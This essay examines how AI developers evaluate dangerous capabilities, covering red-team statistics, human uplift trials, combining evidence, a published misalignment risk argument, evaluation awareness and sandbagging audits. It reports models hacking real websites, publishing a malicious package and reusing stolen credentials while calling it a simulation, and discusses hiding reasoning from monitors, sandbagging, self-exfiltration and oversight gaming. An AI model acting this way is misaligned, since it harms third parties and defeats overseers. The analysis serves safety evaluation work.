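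On the other hand, the laboratory may have less evidence than it thinks. Suppose it made ten attempts on each of six practice networks, and all ten attempts on a network always succeed or fail together. Then it has only six independent observations, and the upper bound on the share of networks that the model can take over is 39%. The criminals can also look for an easy network instead of attacking an average one, and they can raise their chances by learning from each failure and changing their approach. The laboratory's own staff will have changed their approach between attempts too. If they used the notes file only in the last ten attempts, only those ten tested the best available set-up, and the bound goes back up to 26%.

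The laboratory learns more from the attempts if it records how far each one got, because a model that usually fails at the fifth step is much closer to being dangerous than one that never passes the first, although both score zero. Suppose the attack has six steps and the model passes each of them 60% of the time. It completes the whole attack in 0.6⁶, or 4.7%, of attempts, which is just compatible with 60 failures. If a later checkpoint passes each step 80% of the time, the completion rate rises to 26%.

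Zhang argues that whether a developer should report success within five tries or within 100 depends on the attacker's time and money. Fable 5's testers spent 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but that figure doesn't show how many attempts they made. They could have tried hundreds of different ideas or many variations on a few. The result shows that a universal jailbreak was hard to find, but it doesn't measure an attacker's chance of success.

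### The missing comparison

The laboratory's threshold concerns what the model can do alone, so a successful attack would be enough to show that the model has crossed it. Thresholds in biology mostly concern how much the model helps people, and measuring that requires a baseline. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, object that red-team reports rarely include one. Testers show that they got something harmful from the model, but not what they could have done with a search engine.

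The objection applies to much current practice. In a trial of Mythos 5.1, five biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using language models, and had 16 hours to devise a way of protecting a crop from an engineered disease. The graders couldn't reliably tell the plant specialists' work from the generalists', which suggests that the model made up for much of the expertise the generalists lacked. Seven of nine participants thought the task would be impossible without the model, but no team worked without it to test this.

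Anthropic ran a similar exercise for Mythos 5.2 in November. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The same estimate for work done with Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. thezvi agrees with Anthropic that the model is below the threshold for novel weapons, but asks what result would have changed that conclusion. That is a fair question, and a control group alone would not answer it, because the developer also has to decide beforehand how large a difference is too large.

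### What the trials have found

In an *uplift trial*, researchers assign people, preferably at random, to work with or without the model and compare the results. Vaccaro and colleagues divide the performance of the group with the model by that of the group without it, so a ratio of 1 means the model didn't help and 5 means five times the performance. They also want the model tested on the task alone, to show whether the person contributes anything.

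Two large studies used models from around mid-2025 and had very different results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices in a real laboratory, while *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave novices problems to solve at a computer.

| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
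|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 people, most with little biology experience | 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments |
| Assignment | Random | Random for 47; the other 10 alternated between conditions |
| Task | Five laboratory tasks that together model the production of a virus, over 39 four-hour sessions | Eight sets of questions and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest |
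| Comparison group | Internet without language models | Internet without language models |
| Main result | 5.2% completed the core tasks with models, 6.6% without | 4.16 times as accurate with models |
| 95% interval for the ratio | 0.24 to 2.62, around 0.79 | 2.63 to 6.87 |

The models were of the same generation, so the difference probably comes mainly from the tasks. Laboratory work takes manual skill as well as knowledge, and a model can supply only the knowledge. In the laboratory study, participants in both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, ahead of any model. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often named the wrong materials for a harder task. On the computer-based tasks, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert score.

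The laboratory result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Only nine people completed the core tasks, four with models and five without, and the interval is consistent with models raising the success rate 2.6-fold. The group with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. It also grew cells about six days sooner, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3%, a difference that narrowly missed significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all five tasks after the trial, they estimated a modest 1.42-fold improvement on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes the possibility of no effect.

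A trial of this size also cannot detect small but dangerous changes in the rate of a rare event. If a model raised novices' success rate from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, as in the earlier example, a group of 77 would average 0.08 successes without the model and 0.77 with it. About 43% of such trials would record no success in either group, and almost none would find a significant difference.

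The computer study has different problems. Participants knew which group they were in, most of those in the second cohort did a single task, and a few found published answers to some questions online. But the effect is large enough that these flaws are unlikely to explain all of it. The models alone often did better than novices who had their help, which means the novices were using them badly. People who learn to use them better could gain more. Safeguards didn't seem to be much of an obstacle, as 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information.

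The results of developers' own trials mostly fall between these. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a 2025 trial in which Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had Claude without its safeguards. Vaccaro and colleagues list a ratio of 2.5 for Claude Opus 4, which was statistically significant, and 1.7 for Claude Sonnet 4, which was not. They give no confidence intervals, but with groups this small the intervals must be wide. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that the company's small laboratory study found no uplift. However, everyone did surprisingly well, including people with only the internet, which may have left little room for a model to help.

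Later models seem to help more with planning. For Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, participants in a trial on virology protocols averaged 0.27 without a model and scored up to 0.68 with it, a ratio of 2.5. Protocols written with Mythos Preview contained an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those written with Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Section 2*, a digest of Anthropic's system card. Any one of these failures could presumably ruin the work.

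Trials on hacking are rarer. Vaccaro and colleagues list one by Meta, in which 62 employees attempted a cybersecurity challenge and the model made no significant difference. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports on a 24-hour live contest in which people worked with an AI assistant while autonomous agents attempted the same challenges. That comparison shows what a person adds to a model, rather than how much the model improves a person's performance.

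### Whether every model needs a trial

The usual objection to requiring baselines is that trials are too slow and expensive to run for every model. Hong's participants spent eight weeks in the laboratory, and the paper appeared six months after they finished. If the invented laboratory had a biological threshold and began such a trial on its fourth checkpoint in week 16, the participants would finish in week 24, three weeks after the model is forecast to reach the cyber alert line. Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment.

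The cost of a trial depends heavily on how small an effect the developer needs to detect. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest making a trial large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest worrying effect, for example a fivefold increase. If 6.6% of the comparison group succeeds, as in Hong's trial, detecting a fivefold increase would take about 45 people per group, according to a standard approximation for a one-sided test. Hong's trial was large enough for that, but detecting a doubling would take about 440 per group.

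Vaccaro and colleagues accept that trials cannot keep up with model releases. They propose using past trials to estimate how uplift rises with benchmark scores, predicting it for each new model, and running a new trial when the prediction passes a set limit or needs checking. The idea is sensible, but there is little data to support it. Their table of published results has nine entries, some without a ratio or sample size, and the tasks differ so much that a ratio of 2 may mean different things in different trials. Laboratory success also seems to depend on skills that benchmarks hardly measure.

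For now, a developer could run a human trial once or twice a year on its strongest model, with the same tasks and new participants each time. Between trials, it could give its red team the same tasks and scoring guide, then compare the experts' results with those of a recent no-model group. The comparison would be rough, because the trial participants would be novices and the experts would not have been randomly assigned. But it would cost little more than the red teaming and would be better than asking participants how they think they would have done without the model.

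## Combining the results into one judgement

The invented laboratory's test score reaches the alert line only with an allowance for weak elicitation, and its red team saw the model fail in all 60 attempts. These results are in different units and support different conclusions. Someone has to combine them into a single answer, because the safeguards depend on whether the model has crossed the threshold.

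OpenAI starts with the Capabilities Report, in which staff also note anything that should change how a reader interprets the automated scores. After reading it, the Safety Advisory Group can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a deep dive.

OpenAI calls for "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, and sets no weights. It leaves the group to decide what should happen if the scores pass and the experts then find little, or if the experts find something the scores didn't show. OpenAI promises to document the group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the results and the recommendation.

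The group needs to know how far the results are separate pieces of evidence, which a list of scores would not show. For each result, the report should probably state which checkpoint and variant the testers used, how large a token budget they allowed, who chose the tasks, and what outcome would have counted as crossing the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum adds error margins and known gaps, such as weak elicitation.

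### From cheap tests to costly ones

Developers usually start by comparing a model with an older one, then run a bottleneck test, and then simulate an attack. Each step takes more resources than the one before but depends on fewer assumptions. The comparison depends on more dangerous models scoring higher on benchmarks, while the simulation depends mainly on the exercise resembling a real attack.

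According to the Frontier Model Forum, whether a comparison is enough depends on how close the model might be to the threshold and how well benchmark scores predict real ability. If the model is far below the threshold, even a large measurement error won't matter. If it is close, a gain of a few points could be real progress towards the danger, and the developer should move to the next test. Developers may also decide in advance that a certain rise in scores, or a certain length of time, will trigger fuller testing however distant the threshold seems.

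A new kind of ability can also be a trigger. If a model learns to interpret images from a laboratory bench, for instance, experts should ask whether this removes an obstacle, even if its general scores are unremarkable. When a model gets past every bottleneck the experts can name, the developer can run a simulation or add safeguards as a precaution. A simulation also shows which scores on the cheaper tests correspond to real ability.

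The Forum notes that developers may prefer to send too many models on for further tests, since missing a dangerous ability is worse than running an unnecessary test. For the same reason, a striking discovery by a red team should trigger the expensive tests, whatever the scores.

Comparing a new model with one already assessed takes the least work, but it also carries over any mistakes in the earlier assessment. In July 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5 partly by comparing it with Claude Fable 5, which it had rated as a "very low" alignment risk. Three weeks later, the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from its models to "low", which made the comparison less reassuring even though Opus 5 hadn't changed.

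### What two clean results are worth

A separate hypothetical case shows how much the combined judgement depends on whether the sources fail together. Before any tests, a developer estimates a 20% chance that its model has crossed a threshold. Its evaluation suite and red team each miss a crossed threshold 30% of the time and correctly clear an uncrossed one 90% of the time. Both report "not crossed".

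If their errors are independent, both will miss a crossed threshold with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and both will clear an uncrossed one with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The chance that the model has crossed the threshold is then

(0.2 × 0.09) / (0.2 × 0.09 + 0.8 × 0.81) = 0.027,

or about 3%. But suppose the suite and the red team always fail for the same reason. Whenever one is wrong, so is the other, and the chance is

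(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.077,

or about 8%. That is exactly what the developer would have concluded from one clean result, so the other source added nothing.

The difference between 3% and 8% can change the decision. Suppose missing a dangerous model is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Stronger safeguards are worthwhile if the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is above 1 in 21, or 4.8%. The developer therefore needs them if the errors coincide (8%) but not if the errors are independent (3%). A correlation of 0.375 between the errors is enough to make stronger safeguards worthwhile (0 means unrelated, and 1 means that they always occur together). Hardly any developer could measure the correlation that precisely, because doing so would require many models whose true abilities were already known.

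The final judgement also depends on the starting estimate. As models approach a threshold, the developer should start with a higher chance that the next one has crossed it. If that chance is 50%, two clean results lower it to 10% if their errors are independent and to 25% if their errors coincide.

Several things can make a test suite and a red team miss the same ability:

| What they share | How both can miss the ability | How to make them more independent |
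|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Later training adds the ability after both have finished | Repeat part of the work on the final copy |
| Helpful-only variant | The training that removes refusals also weakens the model | Let some experts jailbreak the ordinary version |
| Prompts and scaffold | The same poor set-up holds the model back | Let the red team build its own tools |
| Threat model | Everyone examines one obstacle, and the model finds a way round it | Give outside experts the attacker's goal without the list of steps |
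| Knowledge of the scores | Experts who have seen a low score give up too soon | Keep the scores from part of the team |
| Evaluation awareness | The model recognises both as tests and behaves differently | Check for this separately |

The hypothetical laboratory's red team used the pattern of scores to decide where to start. This was a good use of two weeks, but it made the team's findings less independent of the scores. The laboratory could have shown the scores to only half the experts and let the others choose their own targets.

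Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 using the same earlier helpful-only snapshot for much of its red teaming, its uplift trials and its automated tests on known biological weapons, so any weakness in the snapshot could have affected all three kinds of evidence at once. Even though it was helpful-only, the snapshot sometimes refused or underperformed. Anthropic doesn't think this made much difference to its conclusions. It ran the automated tests on new weapons with the final model.

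### When the sources disagree

A split result is not a draw. If one source in the invented case reports "crossed" and the other "not crossed", the chance of a crossed threshold is

(0.2 × 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.37.

The probability of a crossing rises from 20% to 37% because these sources miss a real crossing more often than they raise a false alarm. In practice, the developer can improve on this estimate by finding out why the sources disagree.

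If the score is low but the red team has one striking success, the success deserves more weight, provided it is real. The staff should check whether the model looked up the answer, whether the target had its normal protections, and how much of the work the expert did. OpenAI's experts, for example, noticed that GPT-6 Astra's first browser attack had worked on a copy with weaker protections. If the success is real and the threshold concerns what the model can do alone, the model has crossed it, however low the score. The developer should then find out what its test suite is missing. If the threshold concerns help for novices, an expert's success proves less, and the developer needs a trial with novices.

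The opposite case, a high score and a failed red team, is harder because a failure has many possible causes. Mythos 5.1 is an example. One of the automated tests for new biological weapons asked the model to design RNA sequences after studying laboratory measurements of others. It did better than at least three quarters of the 57 skilled people who had taken the same test. Another test asked it to predict whether altered virus shells would assemble correctly and, using its own knowledge, it did better than a straightforward use of a specialised protein model. The model passed Anthropic's benchmark for "notable capability" on both tests.

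The red teams found Mythos 5.1 much less impressive. Testers had complained of repetitive designs and unjustified figures. Anthropic added poor strategic judgement and misrepresentation of published findings to the list, and considered all four weaknesses disqualifying. It concluded that the model had not crossed the higher of Anthropic's two weapons thresholds.

A good reason to side with the experts here is that the model had two hours and a well-defined problem in the RNA test, whereas developing a new weapon would take long, open-ended research in which errors build up. Anthropic calls its automated tests necessary but not sufficient for this judgement. But if high scores alone could never show that a model has crossed the threshold, then once the model passes the tests, a finding of "not crossed" rests entirely on the red team. Anthropic also thinks the model's weaknesses were somewhat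 worse in the variant the experts used, and reports that better prompts and tools partly fixed them, although gaps in ideas and knowledge remained.

Anthropic admits some uncertainty about the result. It did not change the verdict, but in effect it acted on part of its doubt by giving Mythos 5.1 the same biology safeguards as Mythos 5, which are stricter than those on Anthropic's weaker models. This is a reasonable way to handle a disagreement, as long as the extra safeguards match the danger that the experts may have missed.

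### "Shown to be crossed" and "cannot be ruled out"

The burden of proof determines how much doubt should lead a developer to add safeguards. The developer can add them only if the evidence shows that the model has crossed the threshold, or add them unless the evidence shows that it has not.

The rules lead to very different decisions in the invented case. If the developer needs 95% confidence that the model has crossed, it would do nothing even after warnings from both sources, because two independent warnings raise the chance only to 92%. If it acts whenever the chance is above 5%, it would add safeguards unless both sources report "not crossed" and their errors are mostly independent.

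Under the "shown to be crossed" standard, an error mostly harms the public, who had no part in the decision. Under "cannot be ruled out", an error means the developer loses time and sales, and its customers lose useful help. Anthropic accepts that the cyber classifiers on Fable 5.1 will block some harmless requests, including legitimate questions from security engineers. When the danger is mass death, this seems the better error to risk, because the engineers can complain and the developer can correct the filter.

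Developers already use the cautious rule for some thresholds. Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 can significantly help someone with basic training make a known weapon, and "conservatively" assumes that it can. OpenAI acted in August 2026 because it could not rule out that Astra had a Critical level of hacking ability. However, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the higher weapons threshold, while admitting uncertainty. A company will find it easier to treat a threshold as crossed when it has already built the protections that go with it.

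The "cannot be ruled out" rule is weak because nobody can rule anything out completely. As models saturate the tests, the rule could apply to every new model and no longer separate more dangerous models from less dangerous ones. A developer can limit this problem by stating how small the remaining chance must be and what evidence would show that it is. Without a number, staff under pressure to launch on time can choose whichever meaning of "rule out" lets them do so.

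### Why the inability argument worked, and what replaces it

Until 2025, companies mostly avoided these problems because their models were clearly not capable enough. In January of that year, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reported that Lawrence Chan, a researcher at METR, thought laboratories implicitly relied on low benchmark scores to justify releases. A model that failed a biology quiz was very unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon. In April 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its models' "own limitations" had given it confidence that they were safe to deploy.

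The inability argument is attractive because it covers many situations. If a model can't do the dangerous thing, it doesn't matter much who uses it, whether they jailbreak it, or whether someone steals the weights. The developer also doesn't need to know anything about the model's motives.

Once a model is capable of causing a harm, the developer has to show that something else will prevent it. For malicious users, OpenAI lists three possible claims: that the model reliably refuses and resists jailbreaks, that monitoring stops misuse before it reaches an unacceptable scale, or that only trustworthy people have access. For a misaligned model, the possible claims are that it cannot carry out the harm by itself, that it has good values, that it follows its instructions, that people and other models oversee it effectively, or that it lacks the access it would need.

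Most of these claims concern a whole system of software, staff and access rules, which can fail through ordinary mistakes. Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025. The Next Web reported that for the next eleven months, those classifiers did not run on conversations with contractors who were rating the models' answers. According to thezvi, the traffic carried an "internal use" flag, and the gap covered about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. A red team could have attacked the classifiers for months without learning that this traffic bypassed them. Anthropic worried most that there might be other similar mistakes.

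Near AGI level, the inability argument mostly fails, because a model that matches people at most intellectual work will match them at much of the dangerous work too. The developer then has to rely on safeguards and on evidence that the model does not seek to cause harm. The latter is harder to get, because a very capable model with bad aims might behave well whenever anyone is watching.

### The forecast of January 2025

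The Transformer article also quoted a prediction by Buck Shlegeris that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". His organisation, Redwood Research, develops tests of whether safeguards can contain a model that is trying to defeat them. He was right about the direction, but the arguments failed at different times for different dangers.

In biology, the argument from inability started to fail within about four months, when Anthropic put its first weapons classifiers on its models. But OpenAI relied on the same argument in August 2025 when it published the weights of gpt-oss, a weaker model. So by the end of the forecast year, the argument was in doubt for the strongest models in biology and still usable elsewhere.

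The larger change came in 2026. In April, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the general public because its abilities had grown so much. In June it released Fable 5 to everyone, and its case for release depended on how hard the safeguards were for testers to break. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, in which a group of agents runs without people knowing. This finding weakened the argument that a misaligned model could not act on its own.

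In September 2026, Anthropic was still using the inability argument for automated research. It argued that Mythos 5.1 was not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones, and that AI had not doubled the pace of the company's progress. Its main evidence on replacement was its staff's months of experience with such models, because its most concrete tests were saturated.

Chan had warned in the same article that developers were "not at all" ready for the change. Geoffrey Irving, research director of what is now the UK's AI Security Institute, wrote in August 2024 that nobody could yet build full safety cases for much more advanced models. A *safety case* is a structured, evidence-based argument that a given activity with a model is acceptably safe. A release can go well even if the argument for it was incomplete, so the fact that companies have since released much more advanced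 models doesn't show that Irving was wrong.

### Anthropic's argument in August 2026

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report comes closest to such an argument among published documents. According to *Section 2*, Anthropic's February 2026 policy had put less emphasis on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on overall risk. The report covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment part has the most explicit structure.

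thezvi sets out the argument in detail. Anthropic starts with eight ways in which a misaligned model could contribute to catastrophe. The model could hold back broadly on safety research, undermine particular safety projects, plant backdoors in code, or poison the training data of later models. It could also copy itself out of the company, keep running inside without permission, interfere with other developers, or distort the decisions of major governments.

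Anthropic then divides misalignment into three kinds. It may already know about the misalignment. The misalignment may be unknown but *pervasive*, which means that it would affect the model's behaviour across many situations. Or it may be unknown and *context-dependent*, appearing only in conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. For each kind, the expected harm is

chance that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents.

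Anthropic adds up the three results to get the total. It doesn't have good numbers for these factors, so it supports them with claims in words:

| Anthropic's claim | A weakness in it |
|---|---|
| Models probably lack strong covert abilities | The evidence comes largely from tests, and a model with such abilities might hide them there |
| Expected harm from known misalignment is low | This leaves out smaller harms |
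| Severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely | Anthropic must be good at noticing it |
| Expected harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment is low (less confident than for pervasive misalignment) | The argument rests mostly on experience with current and earlier models |
| People would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Monitoring has to catch at least one attempt in time |
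| They would be "somewhat likely" to prevent it if unknown misalignment were pervasive | If nobody has noticed the misalignment, nobody is likely to have acted against it |
| The eight pathways cover the important dangers | A model could do great harm incidentally while pursuing some other goal |
| Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Someone might plant a flaw for a limited purpose and cause much worse damage |

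Covert abilities are those that would let a model escape oversight, for example by reasoning without leaving a trace in its written thoughts or by disguising what it does. Anthropic concedes that it may have misjudged these abilities, and that many of its other claims would fail if models had strong ones. Several of the seemingly separate barriers in its argument depend on Anthropic being able to see what its models do, so they could fail together, like two tests with a common cause of error.

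Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a severe misalignment exists, and that 10% of its harm would get past the safeguards. The expected harm is then 1% of the full harm. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that the models have strong covert abilities, in which case both figures rise to 50%. The expected harm becomes

0.9 × (0.1 × 0.1) + 0.1 × (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.034,

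or 3.4% of the full harm. An unlikely error in one claim has more than tripled the total.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic sees less than it thinks. According to thezvi, models in one evaluation had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only through a large review after the events at OpenAI. In another mistake, the process that calculated rewards had access to the model's written reasoning in 5.1% of Mythos Preview's training episodes and 2.7% of those for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Such training can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to a grader, and Anthropic believes this made Mythos Preview's reasoning harder to monitor.

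Eighteen days after the report appeared, Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 had somewhat stronger covert abilities than Anthropic's earlier models. It was among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks without detection. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor, but left the risk rating at "low".

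That rating had already risen. It was "very low" in the February report, and "very low, but higher than" for earlier models when Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview in April. In August, Anthropic raised it to "low". It thought its claims probably still supported "very low", but recent cybersecurity incidents had made it less certain. thezvi rightly objects that the total risk can't be lower than "low", because Anthropic gives that rating to the risk from engineered misalignment alone. thezvi also isn't aware of any strict definition of "low" or "very low", so it is hard to know how much the change means.

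The argument also barely covers harms that a model could cause quickly. In its pilot risk report on its models as of summer 2025, Anthropic offered strong reassurance only about harms that would require a model to act reliably and undetected for a long time. Although hacking incidents led to the higher rating in August, the report has no separate threat model for cyberattacks.

The evidence on automated research is thinner. In February, Anthropic rated this risk as very low, partly based on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR's review found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion, and that the survey revealed little about overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic rated the risk as "low" and acknowledged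 that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before. More evidence of this quality would not have helped much if it had come from the same staff, with the same impressions of the model.

Anthropic did use numbers for new biological and chemical weapons. thezvi reports Anthropic's estimates as a 1–10% chance that a given well-resourced actor tries to develop such a weapon, a 1–10% chance that the attempt succeeds, and a 5–20% chance per decade that somebody then uses the weapon or lets it escape. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for a single actor. Anthropic's overall range, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, would fit about ten such actors.

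The top of that range is 400 times the bottom, so we can't conclude much from it alone, but critics can challenge particular steps in the estimate. thezvi thinks the estimated chances of an attempt and of eventual use are both too low, given how states have behaved. thezvi also points out that the chance of success should depend on how much the AI helps. If a better model raised that chance from 10% to 30%, the top of the range would rise from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 17.

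## Checking whether the model behaves differently under test

Combining test scores with red-team findings only works if the model behaves in tests as it would elsewhere. But it may recognise that it is being tested (*evaluation awareness*), and it may deliberately underperform (*sandbagging*).

Evaluation awareness matters most in tests of what a model tends to do, such as whether it stays inside its sandbox or admits a mistake. If a model recognises the test and behaves better than usual, its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it will behave in real use. Sandbagging matters in capability tests, where it makes a low score weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. A high score is still evidence of ability if the model achieved it without cheating.

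A model can underperform without planning to deceive anyone. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe two ways a developer might cause this by accident. Training meant to remove dangerous knowledge may only suppress it, and training against refusals may stop the model from openly refusing but leave it quietly underperforming. The second risk applies directly to helpful-only variants. thezvi expects developers to catch conscious sandbagging over time, but is less hopeful about underperformance from a lack of motivation, which thezvi thinks already exists to some extent.

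### How often models recognise a test

Evaluators can read a model's written reasoning, examine its internal activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes text), or simply ask it. The results look quite different:

| Model | What evaluators measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | Written reasoning about evaluation, in Apollo Research's tests for scheming | Up to a third of runs |
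| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Written remarks about being in a test | Rose from 20% to 80% during training |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Internal signs of suspicion with no written remark | About 29% of transcripts |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | Telling tests from real use when asked | 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (2026) | The same | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | The same | 0.89 |

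How often a model appears to mention being tested depends on what the grader counts as a mention. The marking guide in *Value Leakage* (2026) counts hedged comments such as "this might be a test" and remarks about a sandbox or an artificial scenario. It counts a model noticing that a request is harmful only if the model connects this to a test. Such a guide could give a high rate in a hacking exercise, where "sandbox" is an ordinary technical word, even if the model does not suspect a test.

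Looking only at what models write also misses a lot of test awareness. Models that don't reason at length mention evaluation in under 1% of cases, but their behavior doesn't clearly suggest that they are unaware of it. The 29% figure for Mythos Preview, which Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reported, comes from the model's activations and covers only suspicion that it did not write down. Mythos Preview remarked on tests in writing about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6 did. But according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a digest of the model's system card, Anthropic attributed this more to extra refusals and new ways of phrasing them than to a change in how the model reasons about tests.

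The last three results come from *EvalDetectBench*, in which Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 of real use. Each model answered up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether it came from a benchmark or from live use, and the transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The researchers then calculated each model's AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. The AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

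Li and colleagues chose the questions separately for each model, because a set that worked well on one could do little better than guessing on another. The wording of the questions also affected the answers from a single model. On two sets of realistic work tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never answered that the motive was to measure performance, but it usually identified the transcripts as coming from a test. Apparently it could classify the same text as both a practical task and a benchmark.

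The source of the real-use transcripts also biased the results. Every model that judged the transcripts rated Claude Opus 4.5's as the most like real use, and which model wrote a transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores. A developer that tests its model on another company's transcripts could therefore overestimate or underestimate the model's awareness of being tested.

Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound. A model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that it answers honestly, which nobody has tested. Even a model that can recognise a test may not think about it while working, or may think about it without changing its behaviour.

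OpenAI calls a model's written reasoning about grading, rewards or monitoring "verbalized metagaming". If the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test result is supposed to mean, OpenAI calls it "oversight gaming". The rate of oversight gaming is more useful to a developer, but OpenAI can only count the cases in which the model writes its reasoning down.

### What happens when a model is less suspicious

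If awareness of being tested improves a model's behaviour, reducing that awareness should make the behaviour worse. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed the internal representations linked to evaluation awareness and repeated the behavioural tests. The model became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions from an operator and to help with misuse. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little.

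The ordinary tests made the model look slightly better than it was, but apparently not on the behaviours that worry Anthropic most. This is only partly reassuring, because Anthropic has no direct evidence that the method would reveal misalignment that appears only when a model thinks the situation is real, and it did not use the method in its most realistic tests.

A model can also behave worse because it thinks it is in a test. Anthropic later assessed the three incidents in which its models hacked real websites, and a fourth it had found since. In each case, the prompt had said there was no internet access. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. It wrote repeatedly that all this was a simulation.

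Anthropic had first reported that the models seemed to believe this. It then reran Mythos 5 from points within the transcript, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown single results from the incident without the rest of the transcript, were much more likely to read them as coming from a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue. When a model writes "this is a test", it may therefore be making an excuse as well as stating a belief, and counting such remarks doesn't separate the two.

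Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed the attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

Before release, Anthropic had rated Mythos 5 as roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8, slightly behind Mythos Preview and ahead of all other earlier Claude models. It had also noted occasional reckless or destructive actions, but acknowledges that its auditing gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tested the model on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted systems.

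Anthropic has since built one. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in about 30%. In a reconstruction of the PyPI incident, the newer models did harm only after writing that the environment was simulated. This time they were right, so it is hard to say what they would have done on the real internet.

### Games with a known answer

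A developer that finds no flaws in an ordinary audit can't tell whether the model has none or the auditors missed them. In an *auditing game*, one team trains a model with a hidden flaw and another tries to find it, so everyone can see afterwards what the auditors missed.

Taylor and colleagues, mostly at the UK's AI Security Institute, ran such a game for sandbagging. The builders made five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password had to raise each one's score by at least ten percentage points on at least one test, which proved that the ability was there. The other three models didn't sandbag but could have distracting quirks, such as switching languages. The auditors, a team of three or four people, didn't know which were which.

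In the first phase, they had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. They classified one of the five models correctly, missed one sandbagging model and wrongly judged all three honest models to be sandbagging. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. They found the sandbagging model they had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly, compared with an average of 2.5 for random guessing.

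The training itself worked much better than these scores suggest. A single correct example from the test brought out the full ability of every sandbagging model. But it sometimes raised the honest models' scores too, so a jump in score didn't prove that a model had been holding back. Examples from other tests did not work, and neither did training against refusals.

The game was in some respects harder for the auditors than real life, because the builders trained the underperformance in directly and the models never had to reason about it in writing. But a model that underperforms to pursue its own goals might resist retraining better than one locked with a password, which may have made the game easier. Five models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate a detection rate.

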